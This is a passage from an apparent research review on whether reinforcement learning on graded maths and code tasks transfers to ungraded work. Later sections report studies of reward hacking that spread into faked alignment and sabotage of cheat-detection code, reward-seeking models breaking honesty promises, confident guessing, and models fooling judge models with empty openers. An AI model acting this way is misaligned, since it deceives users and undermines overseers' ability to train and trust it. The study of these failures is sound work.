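|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| 20,000 examples, once | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% | 0.93 |
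| 2,500 examples, eight times | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% | 1.10 |
| 20,000 examples, eight times | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% | 1.42 |

The model trained for eight passes on 2,500 examples beat the one trained for a single pass on 20,000 on all five of these tests. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the SFT models made one and a half passes through their data, or about 140 updates, so training may have stopped while scores were near their lowest. Ren and colleagues found that responses got much longer early in training and then shorter again as scores recovered, which suggests that the model learns to copy the length of the examples before it learns to reason well.

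Differences in testing also matter. On HaluEval, the base model scored 35.7% in Huan and colleagues' tests and 54.7% in Ren and colleagues' tests. In the latter, the score rose to 72.8% after all eight training passes instead of collapsing.

The quality of the solutions made a large difference. When Ren and colleagues replaced the long solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and the mathematics scores fell slightly. The model also has to be capable enough to benefit. The same training helped the 14-billion-weight model in many subjects but did little or nothing for one with 1.7 billion weights.

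Training on final explanations alone improved open-ended conversation more than training on full solutions that included the thinking. The AlpacaEval score was 2.11 with only the explanations and 1.42 with the full solutions. This fits the earlier evidence that performance on general questions depends more on how a model writes its answers than on how it thinks.

Other studies also suggest that the examples matter as much as the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on its tests when the training prompts varied in wording and the answers included worked reasoning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), SFT carried over much better with data from a model trained by reinforcement learning than with data from Qwen3-14B, though still not as well as reinforcement learning. Ren and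 colleagues also compared their SFT with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but the comparison did not match total computing power, and GRPO is sensitive to its settings.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also teach a model something unintended. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 false mathematical claims, each with a counterexample. Before training, the model recognised 27% of true theorems as true. Afterwards it recognised none, and made up counterexamples to them instead. Every claim in its training data was false, so the training never required it to recognise a true one.

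Reinforcement learning then raised the figure to 65%, although all of its training claims were false too. This worked well only when the reward was for a complete counterexample. When the reward included partial credit and a penalty for giving up, the figure reached only 34%. So reinforcement learning can reverse the damage from narrow examples, but with a poorly chosen reward much of the damage can remain.

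### Teaching a model to judge arguments

These reasoning datasets all consist mainly of problems with definite answers. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment on judging whether a critique of an argument is good, a skill that has no answer key. The arguments come from subjects such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The critiques and their expert ratings come from a dataset called LMCA.

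The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. Instead of taking the most likely digit, they calculated an average:

rating = Σ k × p(k), for k from 0 to 9

where p(k) is the probability that the model gives to the digit k. If it gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating is 7.4. In training, they rewarded probabilities clustered around the expert's rating, so that a near miss cost much less than a large error. This also meant that the experts only had to supply ratings. Writing out model reasoning for each critique would have taken them far longer.

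The main measure is a ranking error, which is higher when the judge orders pairs of critiques differently from the expert. In a preliminary test, answering immediately instead of reasoning first raised the untrained Qwen model's error only slightly, from 0.0997 to 0.1082. It raised the error of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, from 0.0501 to 0.0651.

The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate copy of the model on each training set. All five copies improved on critiques they had not seen. On average, they closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Opus 4.8, even though Opus reasoned before answering and rated each critique three times.

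For one of the five divisions, they also trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three. The table gives the ranking errors on its test set:

| Test critiques | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Translated into Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Training for twelve passes cut the English error by about half, even with 262 training critiques instead of 343. As in Ren and colleagues' experiments, a short training run had made a small dataset look less useful than it was. The researchers tried the longer training on only one division, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

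The 343 ratings can't have taught the model much philosophy. Rounded to one digit, they contain at most 343 × log₂ 10, or about 1,140, bits of information, roughly as much as a 160-character text message. The model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed to judge the critiques, and training on the ratings changed which of its existing ways of judging them it relied on.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the worthless critiques written by AI models and 10% of those written by people. The trained model gave none of them a score that high. The trained model might just have learned to distrust fluent, confident AI writing. The way the dataset was built could also have exaggerated how often the untrained model overrates bad critiques, because the researchers used AI judges to select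 the model-written critiques, which favours bad critiques that AI judges like.

To test whether the model relied on style, the researchers had the critiques rewritten in different words. The trained model kept its advantage on the rewrites, so it had not just memorised certain phrases. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because even the untrained model rated a critique and its rewrite almost the same. The model could also have relied on something that rewriting doesn't change, such as the number of separate objections in a critique. The Mandarin translations changed the wording more, and in two of the five divisions the trained model did worse on them than the untrained one after three training passes. Stopping too early may be part of the reason, but the researchers tried longer training only on a division where the trained model was already ahead in Mandarin after three passes.

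This is direct training on an unverified task, so it isn't evidence of transfer from mathematics. But it suggests that a little expert data could sometimes replace an automatic grader. A judge trained on a few hundred expert ratings can then rate millions of critiques, with one quick calculation for each. Of Wei's five properties, the judge provides speed, scale and a continuous reward, but its ratings are noisy.

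That noise matters more in training than in testing. The trained judge overrated none of the 100 worthless critiques in that test set, but a judge with a true failure rate of 3% would do the same about one time in 20. Nobody had written those critiques to fool it. If a model in training produced five million critiques, as many attempts as R1-Zero made, and even 0.1% of them fooled the judge, the model would be highly rewarded for 5,000 bad critiques and learn to write more like them. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

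They have not yet used the judge to train a model to write. The ability to judge arguments doesn't guarantee the ability to write them, and this model learned only to produce a digit. To test whether better judgement leads to better arguments, researchers could train a model to write critiques that the judge rates highly, then ask experts who had no part in the original ratings to compare them with critiques it wrote before this training.

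## What is learned that could carry over, and what bad habits come with it?

RLVR mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has, though researchers disagree about whether it can also add new ones. Some of these abilities, such as checking an answer before giving it, are general and could help with tasks that no program can grade. But the same training can teach a model to guess, cheat, or work out what its grader rewards, and these habits can carry over too.

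### Habits and tricks

A model trained on programming tasks may learn to read the documentation first, run the tests afterwards, and drop an approach that isn't working, which researchers call backtracking. On long tasks, it may also learn to keep notes that it can still understand later. These habits would be useful for researching a legal question. The model will also learn things that wouldn't help with that, such as where to put functions in a file. How much transfer to expect depends partly on how much of what the model learns is useful outside programming.

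There is some reason to think that much of what is learned could carry over. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which reinforcement learning mainly helped models organise abilities they already had, such as planning and reflection, and had little effect on their factual memory or arithmetic. In that research, most of the improvement was at points where the reasoning could go in different directions. Liu and colleagues examined 1,024 responses from a small model training on mathematics and found that the tokens the model was least sure about were mostly words that steer the reasoning, while those it was surest about mostly stated facts or finished a word. Deciding to try another approach is much the same in algebra as in law, so better decisions at these points could plausibly carry over. But the word counts only show where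 the model is unsure, which may not be where it learns most.

A more direct test is whether a trained model uses its reasoning at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at every token and made it answer at once. Their measure is

CIR = (1 ÷ T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), for k from 1 to T

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. The model gives its final answer a probability of p_k after the first k tokens of its reasoning and p_T after all T tokens. JS measures how far apart the two probabilities are, and is zero if they are equal. A CIR near zero means that the model's answer was already fixed before it started to reason.

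Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of generated problem. The score fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague to follow, a copy trained to answer immediately did about as well or better. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, the model found a shortcut, so it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a rough plan. That shortcut won't help with tasks such as writing a memo. But on a geometry task, the model learned to write out calculations that its answer depended on.

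Reasoning reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. It also became more important if the model had first been fine-tuned on a few good examples of reasoning. Companies usually do this fine-tuning before RLVR, so their models may pick up more habits and fewer shortcuts than this small one did.

A habit carries over well only if the model also learns when to use it. The Qwen model in *R2-Write* checked its mathematics but almost never its writing, while Huan and colleagues' fine-tuned model deliberated even over a short email.

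### Can the base model already do it?

A habit that appears during RLVR may have been in the base model all along. Researchers look for such hidden abilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer to a problem has a probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which problems a model can solve at all if it gets enough attempts. Training can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose a test has only two problems, and training makes a model much better at problem A but leaves it unable to solve problem B:

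| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing Qwen and Llama base models with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR on mathematics. The trained models did better when k was small, but once k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

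The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as then practised, makes a model find good solutions more often without giving it new ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To check, the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had a sound solution to five of the six problems the researchers could judge. They found the same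 pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass every test by luck.

For unverified tasks, though, pass@1 usually matters most. A programmer with good tests can have a base model write 128 solutions and keep one that passes, but a client who gets 128 pieces of advice can't pick out the one good one, so an ability that shows up that rarely is almost useless to the client. If training on graded tasks made a model give good advice on the first attempt, that ability would have transferred in a useful way, even if the model had learned nothing new. The loss of range would still hurt work that depends on unusual ideas, such as choosing a research direction.

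Later work suggests that the loss of range can be avoided. Liu and colleagues let training change the model more freely on tokens it was uncertain about than on tokens it was confident about, and their method beat ordinary GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning with a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested longer training and multi-step tasks as ways to get past this limit, and companies now use both.

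*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proposes that models lose solutions because training on one problem also changes how likely they are to use similar solutions on others. A correct method that works on only a few problems can become rarer because it fails on the rest. If this is right, more general methods should survive, so the process that narrows a model's range of solutions might also help its skills transfer.

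Whether a model had an ability beforehand is also a matter of degree. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly one batch of GRPO training reinforces a behaviour:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those answers, and κη is a constant that depends on the training setup. At the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in 20% of answers gets 20 times as strong a push as one that appears in 1%, and a behaviour that never appears gets none. When the developers applied this to safety-relevant behaviours, they found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but that the frequency could change dramatically. So RLVR can transform a model's usual behaviour using only behaviours the model already showed occasionally.

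### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, even a meaningless reward might improve performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used random rewards to train a Qwen model built for mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. About three-quarters of the gain was therefore possible without any information about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

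One of three competing explanations is that the limit on how much a single training step can change a token's probability favours what the model already does. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards would then gradually make common choices more common. This Qwen model already tended to reason in a code-like style, which worked well on these problems.

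The second explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. On newer problems that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) responds to worries about contamination by pointing out that its training problems do not appear in the listed sources of the Qwen model's data, but the main worry is that the model saw the test problems.

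The third explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards regardless of model family. Its supporters calculate that the effect of the limit is too small to matter, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, limits and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separated the effect of the prompt from that of the reward. The researchers gave an OLMo model strings of random tokens instead of problems, and rewarded its answers at random. In one version, they put an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the tokens. The results with and without the instruction differed sharply, as they did for a Qwen and a Llama model. The researchers' explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour by itself, and that some of the random updates then reinforce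 it.

This is good evidence that a short run of RLVR can raise test scores without teaching the model much, but the evidence is weaker for difficult problems, where correct rewards still make a clear difference.

### How much can a pass or fail teach?

Even a correct reward carries very little information. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated the amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measured it in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

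In pre-training, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information. A partly trained model already predicts much of the text, so it gains only about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade, the model gets at most one bit from each complete answer.

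| Training | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, for most of the run | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, answers of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, agent tasks of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

A grade carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average is

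H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.81 bits when two answers in eight are right, and only 0.14 bits when the success rate is 2%.

The 5.3 million graded answers in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, a model could get as much information from 1.8 million tokens of ordinary text, perhaps a dozen novels. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME math exam rose about fivefold, which makes more sense if the model already had most of the necessary knowledge before this training.

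Ord suggests that this inefficiency leads models to learn a narrower range of skills. Pre-training a model to improve at one subject also taught it about thousands of others, so a better score on one test usually meant a better model in general. Reinforcement learning can produce great skill in a narrow area. DeepMind's game-playing programs became far better than people at Go and many Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. As companies rely more on reinforcement learning, Ord expects models to improve less in areas that nobody trained them on.

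Ord presents this as a hypothesis and gives several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. It nearly always helps to know whether a solution worked, but it rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

Learning the history of the Ming dynasty takes many bits because it consists of many separate facts. Selecting one useful habit from a thousand that a model already has takes only about 10 bits, and a habit such as checking for mistakes could be useful in every subject. So Ord's calculation is a strong reason to doubt that RLVR on mathematics teaches a model any law, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it teaches the model to read contracts more carefully. The Atari programs had no such habits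 to select from because they had no pre-training.

### Why pass-or-fail grading rewards guessing

Some habits that pay off in training are unwelcome elsewhere. The simplest is guessing. Suppose a model isn't sure of an answer but has a 10% chance of guessing it, and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else:

expected reward for guessing = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

expected reward for "I don't know" = 0

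When "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected reward if it has any chance of being right. GRPO reinforces guessing. If a group of eight answers contains one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know", the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65. The "I don't know" gets −0.38, the same as the wrong guesses, so training makes it less likely.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing with a probability p of being right has an expected reward of

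p − c × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point the model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points only if it is more than 75% sure. In the same group of eight, a 1-point penalty would give "I don't know" an advantage of about +0.90 and each wrong guess −0.54.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience and reports how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

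We can't tell from these rates how much of the guessing comes from RLVR, because the companies don't publish enough about their training. But the rates do show that a capable model doesn't have to guess often. How often a model guesses matters especially in unverified work, where a client may have no way to tell an invented precedent from a real one.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

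Reward hacking can also spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those tricks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

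The researchers made cheating unusually likely by supplying the tricks and choosing tasks where those tricks worked. But the misconduct that followed is a clear case of transfer from automatically graded tasks to quite different behaviour. OpenAI describes similar results from other experiments, in which models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated settings. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

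One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, which brings the behaviour that earns reward closer to what the developers asked for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this works only partly and that the model can still learn something undesirable.

### Learning what the grader wants

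Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a related habit called reward-seeking, in which a model thinks about what its grader would reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could cheat on a programming test but decides not to because the grader might notice. A simple game-playing program that drives a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward.

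Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims for high grades behaves the same as one that aims to help the user. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task by any means. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

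They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers usually compare such pairs by their log-odds, which avoids understating differences between rates close to 0% or 100%:

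gap = ln(R₁ ÷ (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ ÷ (1 − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates in the two columns. The gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. After more reinforcement learning, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

The late version broke its promise about as often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task as it had before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so even its good conduct seems to have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

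The researchers found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as whether the grader likes single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and company leaders, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set users against company leaders, with no grader involved, the model's choices changed little over the run. The researchers' method also identified the right party in each of three models they had trained to please a known party. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

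It is unclear how widely this applies. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect, but this was a course project on a different model, and o3 may have had much more reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to programming, since a model may think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

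If reward-seeking carries over to unverified tasks, it could make a model less reliable on them. A model advising a client has no test suite to pass, so it might aim for what an imagined grader would approve of, which isn't always good advice.

### Varied training favours whatever works everywhere

Training on many kinds of task is the obvious way to encourage general skills, but it may also encourage reward-seeking for the same reason. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, all 10,000 can reinforce a trick that works only on that kind. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, only 100 updates can reinforce each such trick, while all 10,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works on every kind.

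Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for this kind of selection, describing which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it against actual training runs. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same argument informally: training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances.

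*Physics of RL* uses a simpler model to show when training on more varied tasks leads to more reward-seeking. For each kind of task, a simulated learner can either use a skill specific to that task or reason about the reward. Both approaches can improve with practice, and practice on one task helps somewhat on similar ones. In the model, more variety increases reward-seeking if reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do. If reward-seeking is rarer at the start, more kinds of task are needed for it to become dominant. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that improving a task-specific skill does not improve the reward-seeking approach to the same task.

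One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of checking one's work. Varied training should favour both of these skills as well as reward-seeking, and we can't tell from the theory alone which will spread most. Adding more kinds of task won't necessarily remove reward-seeking, because a model that works out what each grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too.

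Developers can also try to train the good habits directly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. Compared with a model trained with the same computing power, the resulting model did better on over 80% of more than 50 other tests of good behaviour. This is encouraging evidence that good habits carry over too. But a reward-seeking model could do well on such tests by recognising what they reward, so it would be worth repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment on a model trained this way.

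## Can unverified tasks be given a reward of their own?

Developers can reward many unverified tasks directly, so progress on them doesn't depend entirely on skills carrying over from mathematics and code. Usually a model compares each response with a reference answer or a list of criteria. Developers can also score forecasts once the outcomes are known. However, most of these methods need someone to write a good answer in advance, and a model trained long enough against an imperfect judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

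A reward model trained on people's preferences worked well for conversation, but it scores every kind of response in the same general way. The methods below give the grader more information about each task.

| Method | What developers supply | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifier | a reference answer to each question | an answer that another model considers equivalent to the reference |
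| Reference probability | a reference answer to each question | reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely |
| Rubric | a list of criteria for each question | meeting the criteria, in a judge model's opinion |
| Delayed outcome | questions about events | a forecast close to what happened |

All four are direct training, not transfer.

### Comparing free-form answers with a reference

Many questions have a definite answer that a simple program can't recognise. In an example from *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer to a physics problem is "4.9 J", and a rule that compares text may reject "4.9 N·m", although the two are the same amount of work. Ma, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to compare the answers instead. This verifier takes the question, the reference answer and the new answer, reasons about whether the two answers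 match, and prints true or false.

Ma and colleagues collected training questions from the web and kept those with short answers written by people. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, try each question eight times, and removed the questions it got right every time or never. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects from physics to finance.

In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the new verifier also accepted 78.7%, while a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. So the rules rejected many correct answers. The comparison doesn't show how often either checker accepts wrong answers, and it favours the new verifier, which was trained on Gemini's verdicts.

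Better checking made a smaller difference to the trained models' scores. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to engineering, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 60.1% after 120 steps of training with the model verifier and 58.1% after the same number with the rules. The rules probably accepted enough correct answers for the model to learn from.

The same study shows how much direct training in other subjects adds to training in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro before training, 56.9% after training on only the mathematics questions, and 58.9% after training on all subjects. Mathematics alone produced 82% of the gain from training on all subjects. On SuperGPQA, a harder test covering 285 disciplines, mathematics alone produced only 41% of that gain.

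Rule-based rewards can do real damage over a longer training run. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, leaving free-form questions with expert answers. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on these questions and, separately, on school mathematics with long reference answers. One version of the reward came from a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer, and the other came from a verifier trained on the judgements of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

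| Training questions | Exam subjects: rule | Exam subjects: model verifier | Mathematics: rule | Mathematics: model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 65.0% |

Training on more data with the rule eventually made the model worse in both subjects, which Su and colleagues call paradoxical in the 2026 version of their paper. A likely reason is that the rule rewards matching the reference's wording, which a model can get better at without getting better at the subject. The rule also penalises correct answers that are worded differently.

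The reward can also vary with the verifier's confidence. If the verifier prints "correct" with a probability of 80%, the answer can receive a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. These soft rewards raised accuracy in the exam subjects with two of the three training algorithms that Su and colleagues tried, and made no difference with the third.

The model verifier's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final tests. Its grades closely matched GPT-4o's, but a model in training can find grading errors that ordinary answers don't reveal. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a case with the same Qwen judge, in which a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept marking these as correct. Many other strong judges made the same mistake, sometimes for a response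 that was just a colon. The researchers then trained judges that resist such tricks, but those judges may still have other weaknesses.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the reference answer

A judge model isn't needed if the model in training can supply the score itself. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, describe a method called VeriFree. The model reasons about a question, and the training program then puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the model would have written that answer:

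VeriFree reward = P(y* | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the model's reasoning and y* is the reference answer. Training also makes the model more likely to write y* after that reasoning, and does so more strongly when y* was already likely.

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. After sound reasoning, it might assign the reference answer, 47, a probability of 90%. After reasoning that counts the multiples of 15 twice, it might assign 47 only 5%. The rewards would be 0.9 and 0.05. If there is only one correct way to write the answer, this reward equals the average reward that a perfect verifier would give if the model sampled many answers after the same reasoning. It is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer the model samples.

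JEPO, a method from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, uses the logarithm of the same probability:

JEPO reward = log P(y* | x, z)

In the example, the rewards would be about −0.1 and −3.0. Tang and colleagues got better results from a version that averages the probability over several pieces of reasoning before taking the logarithm.

The logarithm matters most for long answers. If a reference proof has 500 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole proof is about 1 in 10²³. A VeriFree reward that small would teach the model almost nothing, whereas the logarithm is about −53, which is easy to compare with the score for other reasoning. But JEPO trains the model just as strongly to write the reference answer after bad reasoning as after good reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages answers that don't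 follow from the reasoning, such as 47 after a calculation that gives 53.

VeriFree did about as well as training with Ma and colleagues' verifier. On MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier, up from 59.8% before training. For smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. However, the training questions all had reference answers of fewer than seven tokens, and most of the tests were multiple choice.

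Tang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on about 22,000 harder mathematics problems, at least 40% of which had answers that their automatic checker couldn't score. JEPO could use all of these problems, while ordinary RLVR could learn only from those the checker could score. On test problems that the checker couldn't score, JEPO improved faster than RLVR and finished slightly ahead, as judged by a model. RLVR improved on those problems too, which is a modest case of transfer to less checkable work within one subject.

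They also trained on proofs, and the model assigned the test set's reference proofs a higher probability after JEPO than after SFT. Nobody graded the model's own proofs, so this doesn't show that it became better at proving things. A valid proof that uses another method might look nothing like the reference. The problem would be worse for a strategy memo, since the reward would favour reasoning that leads to one expert's exact words.

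### Grading with a rubric

A rubric divides the question of whether a response is good into smaller questions that are easier to answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, working at the data company Scale AI, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each training question. A judge model then decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

r = Σ (w × c) ÷ Σ w

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct final answer.

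One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows how two invented answers score on their rubric, with the weights they used in training. Answer A recommends all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but doesn't show a calculation.

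| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |
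| Mentions the risk of giving the full amount | 0.9 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **2.0 ÷ 5.3 = 0.38** | **2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49** |

Answer A recommends five times the reference dose and still earns more than three-quarters of Answer B's reward. Training would reinforce Answer A if the other answers in its GRPO group scored below 0.38. Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as decisive.

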